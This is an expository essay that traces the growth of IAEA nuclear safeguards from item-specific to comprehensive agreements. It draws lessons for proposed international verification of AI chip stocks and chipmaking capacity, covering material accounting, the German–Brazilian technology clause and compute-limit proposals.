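# From item-specific to comprehensive nuclear safeguards as a model for AI chip verification

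## The nuclear precedent and the chip verification problem

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material and facilities out of weapons programmes. They began in the early 1960s as checks on particular reactors and their fuel. Over the next four decades they grew to cover a state's whole civil nuclear industry and to include a search for undeclared plants.

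AI policy researchers are interested in that history because several proposed limits on AI development face a similar difficulty. To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know how many specialised AI chips a state holds and how many more it can make. Verification regimes for chips exist only as proposals. No state has agreed to declare its chipmaking capacity to an international body, and no inspectorate exists to receive such a declaration.

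### The IAEA and nuclear material

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose Statute came into force in July 1957. The Statute tasks it with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. Its inspectors may examine only what a safeguards agreement between the agency and the state allows, and they have no general right to enter a country.

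Inspectors mostly examine nuclear material, which means uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that the Statute lists. A nuclear explosion needs a sufficient mass of atoms that split readily when neutrons strike them, chiefly the isotopes uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Isotopes are variants of one element with different numbers of neutrons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich it, which means raising that share. The agency classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separates it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes need specialised plants and consume material that inspectors can weigh and sample. The other parts of a bomb, such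 as conventional explosives and electronics, are much harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial products.

The agency plans its work around a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn different materials into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium still inside spent fuel one to three months, and uranium below 20% enrichment three to twelve months. These times determine how often inspectors need to visit.

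The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection rules widened in three steps. Between 1961 and 1968, the agency's Board of Governors approved and extended the documents behind item-specific safeguards, which apply only to the materials, facilities and equipment that an agreement lists. In 1971, it approved the model for comprehensive safeguards, which apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In 1997, it approved the model Additional Protocol, which expands what a state declares and where inspectors may go. *IAEA safeguards* (Aparo, 2022), a short history by the head of the agency's safeguards department, traces the last step to the discovery of undeclared material and activities in Iraq in the early 1990s.

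### What inspectors can and cannot conclude

Agreements of all three kinds are still in force, so the IAEA reaches stronger conclusions about some countries than others. The agency reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", a finding it calls the broader conclusion. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

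India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, and the agency's conclusion for them is even narrower. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quotes the agency as concluding that the "nuclear material, facilities or other items" under safeguards stayed in peaceful use. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most observers believe that Israel has them, but the conclusion can still be correct because it covers only the listed items. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer some civil facilities for inspection, and the agency's conclusion covers only the facilities it selects.

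Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA evaluated all the information it had and found no indication of diverted material, undeclared processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The agency accepts that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance" and aims for credible assurance and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

Without access, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, which is different from finding that a state cheated. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities. It also withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine because conditions outside Ukrainian control kept inspectors from some declared material, although it found no sign of proliferation there.

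These judgements require a large but not enormous amount of work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the circuits and send the finished layout to a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC. The layout becomes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

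The manufacturer prints those patterns in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the film, and once the film is developed, an etcher cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Deposition tools lay down new films, and other machines implant atoms, polish the surface and measure the result. The fab repeats this cycle for many layers until each wafer holds a grid of identical circuits, which the manufacturer then cuts apart into dies. Scanners use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and EUV prints finer patterns in fewer steps. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the EUV scanners. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication.

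A fast logic die is of little use unless data reaches it quickly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM at scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips from the leading American designers by the end of 2025.

Packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on a thin silicon layer whose dense wiring connects them. Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and data centre operators install the servers, sometimes thousands of them.

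In Epoch AI's model, the fab makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipment. An inspector stationed at the fab would thus have roughly four months' notice of a new chip. But the inspector could infer little about the number of AI chips from a count of advanced wafers. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and more than 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, personal computers and other products.

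### Why limits on AI development need an account of chips

The most detailed proposals limit the computation that goes into training a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under approval and monitoring. Nobody can read a run's total off the finished model with confidence. What inspectors can constrain is the hardware, since

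operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time.

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If a developer achieves half of that, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need a little over two days. The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

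A small unmonitored share of a very large stock could therefore still be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues reject the easier course of monitoring only new chips. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today will take fewer than 400 in three years.

Hidden data centres are harder to find when they are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that satellites can reliably detect facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from outside. Sales and ownership records help but are incomplete. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to an owner,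 and Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding secret buildings.

Even a good inventory of existing chips goes out of date when a fab ships its next batch. If every new chip enters monitoring as it leaves the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow, and as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Verification therefore depends heavily on controlling production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to do this: watching for new fab construction, restricting access to EUV machines and wafers, and inspecting fabs to confirm that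 they make only an agreed number of chips or only authorised designs.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that production control would work today, because so few companies make the essential machines, memory and packages. They consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible for now because of the size and complexity of such a plant, but expect that to change as the computation needed for a violation falls. They suggest tracking chipmaking tools as well as chips. Their analysis is purely technical and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic controls, which matters because China has its own toolmakers. Among the eight proposals, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison has no separate entry for a census of the tools in a state.

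Researchers are cautiously optimistic about verification more broadly. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres after a few years of serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. Their example scheme needs special hardware inside the data centres, so inspectors must already know where the data centres are. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately but that most other methods need years of research.

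### The argument in four premises

There are two possible ways to account for chipmaking capacity. Supplier-based verification, which resembles item-specific safeguards, tracks tools and chips through the records, servicing and export licences of the firms and states that supply them. Territorial verification, which resembles comprehensive safeguards, would have a state declare all relevant tools and fabs on its soil, whoever built them, and let inspectors check the declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, which suggests that chip verification might develop in the same way. The case for expecting or seeking that development rests on four premises.

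1. **Supplier-based verification loses sight of tools that a state builds for itself.** A foreign manufacturer has no sales record or service log for a machine it did not make. How much this matters depends on whether home-built tools can turn out AI chips in worrying numbers.

2. **A duty covering the whole territory would close that gap.** In law it would, since the origin of a tool would no longer matter. In practice a state can break a duty to declare, and Baker records that comprehensive safeguards, designed with a focus on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

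3. **Inspectors could check compliance with tolerable error and without exposing trade or military secrets.** They would have to catch a violation large enough to matter without raising constant false alarms. They would also have to do it inside factories whose owners guard their production methods closely, and some of those factories may serve military customers.

4. **The states that matter would accept it.** A territorial duty falls hardest on governments with large chip and tool industries, and those governments have the most power to refuse it. Scher and colleagues say outright that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist.

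The effect on the case for a wider duty depends on which premise is false. If suppliers' records continued to capture every important tool, the duty would be a needless expense. If inspectors could not find an undeclared fab, the duty would mainly bind states that intended to comply. If governments refused to accept the duty, the setback might be less final. Baker argues that a limited system whose powers states can extend quickly lowers the legal and cultural barriers to a stronger one, and that states should build the limited system before they need the stronger one.

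## Item-specific safeguards: duties that follow a supplied item

In an item-specific agreement, a state promises not to use the listed items for any military purpose and lets the IAEA check that it keeps the promise. Some agreements list technical information as well as material, plants and equipment.

The standard terms are in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), an IAEA document that specialists usually call INFCIRC/66/Rev.2. It is not a treaty, so its provisions bind a state only when the state signs an agreement that includes them. Two states with item-specific safeguards can therefore have quite different duties.

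### How the rules grew between 1961 and 1968

The IAEA's first safeguards system, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), or INFCIRC/26, applied only to small research facilities, reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and the material in those reactors. It also covered only the first generation of produced material. If a state irradiated supplied uranium, safeguards applied to the resulting plutonium, but not to any new plutonium the state bred by using that plutonium as fuel.

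American officials knew how little the system covered. Shortly before the IAEA's board voted on it, Lay told the US National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* that it was "only a first step" towards controls on every kind of plant from which a state could divert material.

In February 1964, the board extended the rules to reactors of 100 megawatts and above, and to every later generation of material derived from what those reactors produced (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards*, 1964). It also tightened the rules for reactors that burned safeguarded fuel but were not themselves under safeguards. The 1961 rules covered the plutonium from such a reactor only if the safeguarded fuel let it run at more than twice the power it could otherwise reach. For large reactors, the 1964 rules covered at least a proportionate share of the plutonium, and all of it if safeguarded material supplied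 more than 30% of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor.

A full revision, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965. According to Willrich, the board approved it provisionally in February and put it into effect in September, after the IAEA's General Conference of member states had noted it. The revision put large and small reactors under one system and provided for adding procedures for other plants "as necessary". The board added procedures for reprocessing plants in 1966, and for conversion plants, which change the chemical form of uranium, and fabrication plants, which make fuel elements, in 1968. Enrichment plants counted as nuclear facilities, but the board had still written no special procedures for them.

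### What brings an item under safeguards

An item can come under safeguards in three ways. The IAEA may assist a project and attach safeguards to what it provides. Two or more states may agree on a supply deal and ask the IAEA to administer the checks. Or a state may offer its own activities for inspection, as the United States did soon after the system began with four reactors, including a power plant at Piqua, Ohio.

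In each case, the agency also needs a safeguards agreement with the state concerned, because a foreign sale does not by itself give inspectors the right to visit.

Once an agreement covers an item, safeguards also apply to material that no foreign supplier provided. All nuclear material that a state uses, processes or produces in a listed plant comes under safeguards, wherever the material came from. So does any plutonium or other fissionable material that the state produces by using safeguarded material, even in a reactor it built itself. A plant the state built itself is open to inspection only while it holds safeguarded material.

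Plants that handle both safeguarded and unsafeguarded material are difficult to inspect because plutonium atoms from the two sources cannot be told apart. When a home-built reprocessing plant receives both kinds of spent fuel, the state and the agency can agree to confine inspectors to the fuel store until the safeguarded fuel moves into the plant. If the operator cannot process that fuel separately, the whole batch comes under inspection. After processing, the state and the agency choose a share of the output to remain under safeguards, so the duty attaches to a quantity of plutonium and not necessarily to the same atoms.

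Inspectors check designs, audit records, and measure and sample the material. The agency limits routine visits according to a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and so do ten tonnes of natural uranium. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²,

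with enrichment written as a fraction, so that 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% also counts as one.

For a reactor, the agency bases the limit on routine inspections on the largest of three figures: the material on site, the annual throughput and the fissionable material the reactor could produce in a year. If that figure is 8 effective kilograms, inspectors may make at most two routine visits a year, which is low for a reactor that could make a significant quantity of plutonium every year. Above 60 effective kilograms, they have access at all times. The rules also allow special inspections when a report raises concern or something unforeseen needs immediate action.

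### How material leaves safeguards

A state can ask the agency to exempt small quantities of nuclear material from safeguards. The statewide limits include 1 kg of fissionable material, such as plutonium, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The natural uranium limit equals one significant quantity, while the plutonium limit is only an eighth of one. The rules also exempt plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams of it a year, and material produced in very small reactors.

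The agency can temporarily suspend safeguards on limited quantities of material while a state moves them elsewhere for processing, testing or research. For larger amounts of spent fuel being sent for reprocessing, the state has to place other material under safeguards in the meantime. For example, it may substitute uranium enriched to at least 90% for the plutonium in the fuel for up to six months, provided the weight of uranium-235 equals that of the plutonium.

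The IAEA's 1968 rules also let safeguards end altogether in several circumstances:

- The state returns the material to its original supplier, after separating out any plutonium produced in it or ending safeguards on that plutonium.
- The agency finds that the state has consumed the material, diluted it beyond use or lost any practical means of recovering it.
- The material came under safeguards only through use in a listed plant, has left that plant, and no longer contains safeguarded plutonium produced there.
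- The state sends it abroad under other acceptable safeguards.
- The conditions in the agreement cease to apply, for instance because the agreement expires.

With the agency's consent, a state can also remove plutonium from safeguards by substituting at least as much unsafeguarded plutonium with a similar or higher concentration of fissionable isotopes. The swap does not increase the state's unsafeguarded stock, but the plutonium it frees may have come from a reactor that another country supplied. That supplier might reasonably object if it wants its reactor to contribute nothing to a weapon.

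A more serious weakness is that safeguards can end with the contract while the reactor keeps running, which leaves the state benefiting from the supply without the duties attached to it. Later agreements closed this gap by tying their duration to the life of the supplied items and the material produced with them.

### A worked example

Suppose a state buys reactor A from abroad under an agreement that provides for IAEA safeguards. It mines its own uranium and makes the fuel in a plant it built without foreign help. It later builds a reprocessing plant and reactor B, both of its own design. Under the 1968 rules, coverage would change as follows.

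1. **The state mines uranium and makes fuel.** Safeguards cover none of this. The rules leave out mines and ore-processing plants, and the fuel plant is neither a listed item nor a place that holds safeguarded material.

2. **The state loads the fuel into reactor A.** The fuel now comes under safeguards because a listed reactor is using it. So does the plutonium that forms inside it.

3. **The spent fuel goes to the reprocessing plant.** Inspectors may follow it there. The separated plutonium stays under safeguards. The agency can release the leftover uranium, since it came under safeguards only through its use in reactor A and no longer contains the plutonium. When no safeguarded material remains in the plant, the inspectors leave.

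4. **The state puts some of that plutonium into reactor B.** The plutonium remains under safeguards, and inspectors may check it there. Say that it supplies 20% of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, and that reactor B produces 10 kg of new plutonium. Safeguards cover 20% of the new plutonium, or 2 kg. The other 8 kg is free. If the safeguarded share were 30% or more, all 10 kg would be covered.

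5. **The state runs reactor B on home-made fuel alone.** Safeguards cover neither the reactor nor its fuel nor its plutonium. The state can also send this spent fuel through its reprocessing plant in a separate batch, with no inspector present.

Reactor B is not covered because the duty spreads only through physical contact with something already under safeguards. Under the standard rules, this would be true even if its engineers had spent ten years learning their trade on reactor A and then copied it closely. An agreement could cover the copy only through a special clause.

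Inspectors could account for every gram of plutonium from reactor A while reactor B supplied a weapons programme.

### India's 1974 test

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that was never subject to IAEA safeguards and so had no IAEA inspectors. Canada had supplied the reactor under a 1956 agreement, a year before the IAEA came into existence. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India had promised to use this help for peaceful purposes only.

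If an agreement based on the 1968 model had covered CIRUS, all the reactor's plutonium would have been under safeguards, including any produced in Indian-made fuel. India's 1974 test therefore provides little evidence about how well item-specific inspections detected diversion, but it does show that a supplier can place little reliance on a promise it has no means of checking.

India called the explosion peaceful and denied breaking its promise, but Canada disagreed. The 1968 rules allowed the same argument because they refer to use for "any military purpose". Suppliers soon began to rule out all nuclear explosives, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

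### The attempt to reach copies

In June 1975, West Germany agreed to help Brazil with almost every stage of the nuclear industry, including reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Besides equipment, Brazil stood to gain knowledge that it could use to build more plants by itself. In February 1976, the two governments and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement that was meant to cover those plants too. The agreement bans the use of the listed items for weapons, any other military purpose or "any other nuclear explosive device" (United Nations, 1976).

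The agreement's main innovation is to treat transferred technology as an item in its own right. It covers any nuclear facility that either state designs, builds or operates using technical information from the other. The government that sends the information must notify the IAEA of the transfer and include a description if the information concerns reactors, enrichment, fuel or reprocessing. The agency lists this information alongside its inventory of physical items.

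It is hard to prove that engineers used particular information, so the agreement adds a presumption. For twenty years after the agency receives the description, any plant in the recipient state that uses "the same or essentially the same" physical or chemical process counts as a product of the transfer, even if the recipient says its own engineers worked out the design. After twenty years the duty continues, but someone has to show that the plant is based on transferred information.

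If the state in the worked example had accepted these terms when it bought reactor A and the know-how behind it, reactor B would probably come under safeguards, as long as it used the same process and was built within the twenty years.

Fifteen supplier governments adopted a similar idea in January 1978, when they told the IAEA that they would follow common rules for nuclear exports. The agency circulated the rules in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), known as INFCIRC/254. Some of these governments already wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but the rules did not yet require it.

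The guidelines define copies more bluntly than the German–Brazilian agreement does. If a supplier transfers technology for a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, any other centrifuge plant in the recipient state counts as the same type. The same rule applies to reprocessing plants that use solvent extraction, the standard chemical method. For at least twenty years, any plant of the same type that starts up falls under a "conclusive presumption" that it uses the transferred technology, which no evidence can rebut. The period runs from the first operation of the transferred plant, or of the first plant of that type built after a transfer of technology.

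In other respects the guidelines are narrower. The clause covers reprocessing, enrichment and heavy water production but not reactors, so it would not apply to a copy of reactor A. It also covers only technical data "in physical form", whereas the agreement with Brazil covers information in any form. Both cover drawings, but only the agreement covers what a visiting engineer learns in conversation. Both exclude information that is already public.

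Neither text covers a plant that uses a different process. A state that imported jet-nozzle enrichment, which separates isotopes by forcing gas through curved nozzles, could develop centrifuges without triggering the presumption. The supplier also decides which information to designate, and a supplier keen to sell may designate little. The guidelines did not have the force of a treaty, and Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said at the outset that they lacked the laws to apply the technology rules fully.

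The most important limit is that somebody has to know about the copy. Under the German–Brazilian agreement, the recipient government reports plants that use transferred technology. If the supplier believes that the recipient has left one out, it must raise the matter, and the two governments must tell the IAEA if they disagree. The agreement provides for arbitration of disputes but gives inspectors no power to search Brazil for unreported plants, so they would not find a secret copy even though it would be illegal. A rule meant to cover reverse-engineered lithography machines would have the same problem.

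Brazil had a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it renounced after adopting a new constitution in 1988, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An unusually broad item-specific agreement therefore could not assure outsiders about the country as a whole. The programme is not evidence that Brazil broke the agreement's copying clause, because it could have relied on technology the agreement did not cover.

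The agreement is unusually persistent. It stays in force until safeguards have ended on every item and on all later generations of material, and it comes back into force if a new plant based on transferred technology appears after that. In practice, Brazil's comprehensive agreement, which came into force in March 1994, superseded it. The IAEA's web page for *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976* (1976) lists a protocol of October 1998 that suspended safeguards under the older agreement. The suppliers kept their technology clause for longer, and it was still in the version of the guidelines that the IAEA (2000) circulated in March of that year.

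### Item-specific agreements in force today

The IAEA's yearly finding for India, Israel and Pakistan covers only the listed items. These states do not have to report their other material to the agency, so inspectors have no national total to compare with the listed material.

India's main agreement, in force since 2009, covers plants that India has designated as civilian. Some are foreign reactors. Others are Indian-built plants, which an item-specific agreement can include if the state offers them. India keeps its military reactors and several other plants off the list. Coverage therefore depends more on how India divides civil from military work than on where the equipment came from.

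Pakistan's safeguards agreements are of the older, item-specific kind. They cover its power reactors at Karachi and Chashma, which Canada and China supplied, and its foreign-supplied research reactors. They do not cover the reactors at Khushab, which produce plutonium for weapons, or the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

In Israel, inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but have no access to the much larger reactor at Dimona, which most outside experts regard as the source of Israel's weapons plutonium. Although France helped to build Dimona, the reactor is not under item-specific safeguards because France and Israel never placed it under an IAEA agreement. A United Nations conference paper (2025) notes that in 1988 the IAEA's General Conference asked for a study of safeguards in the Middle East "pending the acceptance by Israel" of safeguards on all its nuclear facilities,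 which Israel has still not accepted.

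## Comprehensive safeguards: duties covering all nuclear material in a state

Under comprehensive safeguards, a reactor like Dimona would be open to inspectors regardless of who built it or what the supplier asked for. States without nuclear weapons take on the duty to accept safeguards when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), rather than as a condition of a particular sale. The treaty came into force in March 1970 and requires each of these states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

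The model for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), an IAEA document that specialists usually call INFCIRC/153. The agency's board approved the text in April 1971.

### What the duty covers

In paragraph 1 of the model, the state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium. This covers activities in the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", so a government cannot avoid safeguards by running a plant abroad. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all this material.

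The origin of nuclear material no longer matters. Under the model agreement, the agency keeps a single inventory for the whole state that includes material "irrespective of its origin".

In the imaginary state with reactors A and B, inspectors under item-specific safeguards could follow all the plutonium from the imported reactor A but might see none from the home-built reactor B. Under a comprehensive agreement, the state's uranium comes under safeguards once it is pure enough to make into fuel. The fuel plant, both reactors and the reprocessing plant are open to inspection for as long as they operate. If reactor B produces 10 kg of plutonium, safeguards cover all 10 kg, whatever fuel it burned. Nobody has to calculate what share is safeguarded or show that the engineers copied reactor A. The state also can no longer swap safeguarded plutonium for unsafeguarded plutonium, because all its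 civil stock should be under safeguards.

The agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so the end of a supply contract has no effect on it.

Comprehensive safeguards are narrower than item-specific agreements in one respect. Item-specific agreements prohibit any military use of the listed items, while comprehensive safeguards only verify that material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. India's defence of its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion would fail under that wording. Comprehensive safeguards do, however, allow material to be used in nuclear-powered submarines, because that military use involves no nuclear explosive.

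### From the state's accounts to the inspector's visit

The state does most of the bookkeeping. Plant operators measure what they receive, produce, ship and lose, and a national authority turns their records into reports for the IAEA. The state must report each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the month's end. Inspectors check these reports against their own measurements. The agency also matches the shipments one plant reports with the receipts another reports, including across borders, so a false entry may conflict with another plant's records.

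The accounts start with an initial report on all the nuclear material the state must place under safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement comes into force. The agency builds its inventory from this report and checks it through ad hoc inspections. For these inspections, inspectors may go wherever the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material is present. If the state omits a store of material from the report and no inspection indicates it is there, inspectors have no reason under this rule to visit it.

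The state also provides design information for every plant, covering its purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the path material takes through it. Inspectors may visit to check this information against the plant. Under the model, the information is due "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. In practice, according to the IAEA's glossary, the deadline used to be 180 days before the material arrived, by which time a state could have almost finished the plant. In 1992 the board moved the deadline to when the state decides to build.

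Full safeguards begin after mining, when uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, the state has to report only what it imports and what it exports to states without nuclear weapons, and it may leave out material meant for non-nuclear uses.

The agency uses the design information to divide plants into material balance areas. In each area, operators can measure everything that enters or leaves and determine what is inside when they need to. A small plant might be one area and a large one several. The agency then selects strategic points, the places where inspectors can get all the information they need under normal conditions. Some are measurement points, such as a tank where operators weigh and sample a solution, and others are good positions for a camera or a seal. The state and the agency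 record the points in detailed rules called Subsidiary Arrangements.

On routine visits, inspectors have access only to a plant's strategic points and its records. They compare the state's reports with the records, verify the location and composition of material, and look for the causes of any discrepancy. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, but may make some routine visits without warning.

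Special inspections can go further. The agency may seek one if a state reports an unusual loss, or if information from the state and from routine visits is not enough for the agency to carry out its responsibilities. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. Inspectors may then see additional documents and places, including places the state has not declared. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the board or to arbitration. In an urgent case, the board can call on the state to comply without delay.

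Bunn's lecture notes *International Safeguards* record that IAEA member states strongly discouraged special inspections during the system's first two decades, and that the agency requested essentially none. It sometimes visited a site by invitation instead.

### How much material, and how soon

The model defines the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion includes taking material for weapons, for other explosives or "for purposes unknown". Plutonium that has left peaceful use therefore counts as diverted if the state cannot say where it went, and the agency does not have to find a bomb or prove that anybody intended to build one.

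The burden of proof favours the inspectors in another way. Under the model, the board may report a state to the United Nations Security Council if the agency cannot rule out a diversion. The board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The agency's thresholds are 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The last is higher because the state would still have to enrich the material before using it in a weapon. These figures include allowances for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

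Detection is timely if it comes before the state could finish making the bomb's nuclear components. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the secret plant that will process the material. Under that assumption, the state could convert a pure plutonium compound such as plutonium oxide into a finished metal component in one to three weeks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match this conversion time, although the agency may accept a longer one where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

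Yearly stocktaking is therefore much too infrequent for separated plutonium. Inspectors have to watch for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over many months. Frequent checks help detect abrupt diversion, while detecting protracted diversion depends more on accurate accounts.

### The material balance

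Over a given period, an inspector calculates

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Receipts include plutonium that a reactor produces, and shipments include measured waste and other recorded losses. If the operator has recorded everything correctly and nothing is missing, the answer should be zero.

At most reactors, the amount of material unaccounted for is exactly zero, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. Any other result means there has been a mistake or an assembly is missing. Plants that handle nuclear material as a liquid, gas or powder have to measure it, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the material balance to have a standard deviation of 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 0.3% at a uranium fuel plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel plant and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. Some material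 always stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators usually have to estimate it from a model.

Suppose that a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. It starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 530 kg. The balance is

500 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 530 = 30 kg.

Thirty kilograms is nearly four significant quantities, but a 1% uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A plant that had diverted nothing could therefore easily produce this result by chance.

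The inspectors could set an alarm at a level that an honest plant would exceed in only one year in twenty. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm belongs at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm would then depend on how much plutonium the state takes during the year:

| Plutonium taken | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
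| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

A state that took enough plutonium for one bomb would barely increase its chance of triggering the alarm. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then accuse honest operators more often.

They could also close the balance more often. If the uncertainty fell in proportion to the amount processed, a monthly balance would have a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting an abrupt diversion of 8 kg would rise to about a third. The real gain would be smaller, because a shorter accounting period does not reduce the stock inside the equipment. A state could still spread the diversion out, taking less than a kilogram a month. Twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would also produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years without diversion.

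Bunn therefore concludes that traditional accounting alone cannot rule out the loss of a significant quantity at large plutonium plants. At a small plant handling 80 kg a year, the same 1% error would be only 0.8 kg, a tenth of a significant quantity.

### Why inspectors also need seals, cameras and design checks

Under the model, accountancy is the main measure, and containment and surveillance complement it. Containment uses walls, containers and seals to make it hard to move material without leaving a trace, while surveillance mostly uses cameras.

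A dishonest operator can make the books balance by overstating the plutonium in its waste, borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present, or replacing real fuel with dummies. It can also hide a theft within the expected measurement error, as in the example above.

Seals and cameras help because they detect the movement of material without relying on its weight. Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can check the seal on later visits instead of remeasuring the contents. A seal on a neighbouring plant's store makes borrowing harder. A camera above a storage pool can record a transport container leaving on a day when the operator has declared no shipment. If containment changes unexpectedly in a way that makes removal possible, the state must tell the agency without delay.

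Inspectors check the plant's design because even accurate measurements miss material that bypasses them. A hidden pipe upstream of the measuring tank could remove plutonium before anyone recorded it, and the records would still balance. Inspectors therefore compare the pipes and equipment with the declared design, and do so again when the plant changes. They also keep a list of the equipment that the plant cannot run without, which helps them judge what it can do.

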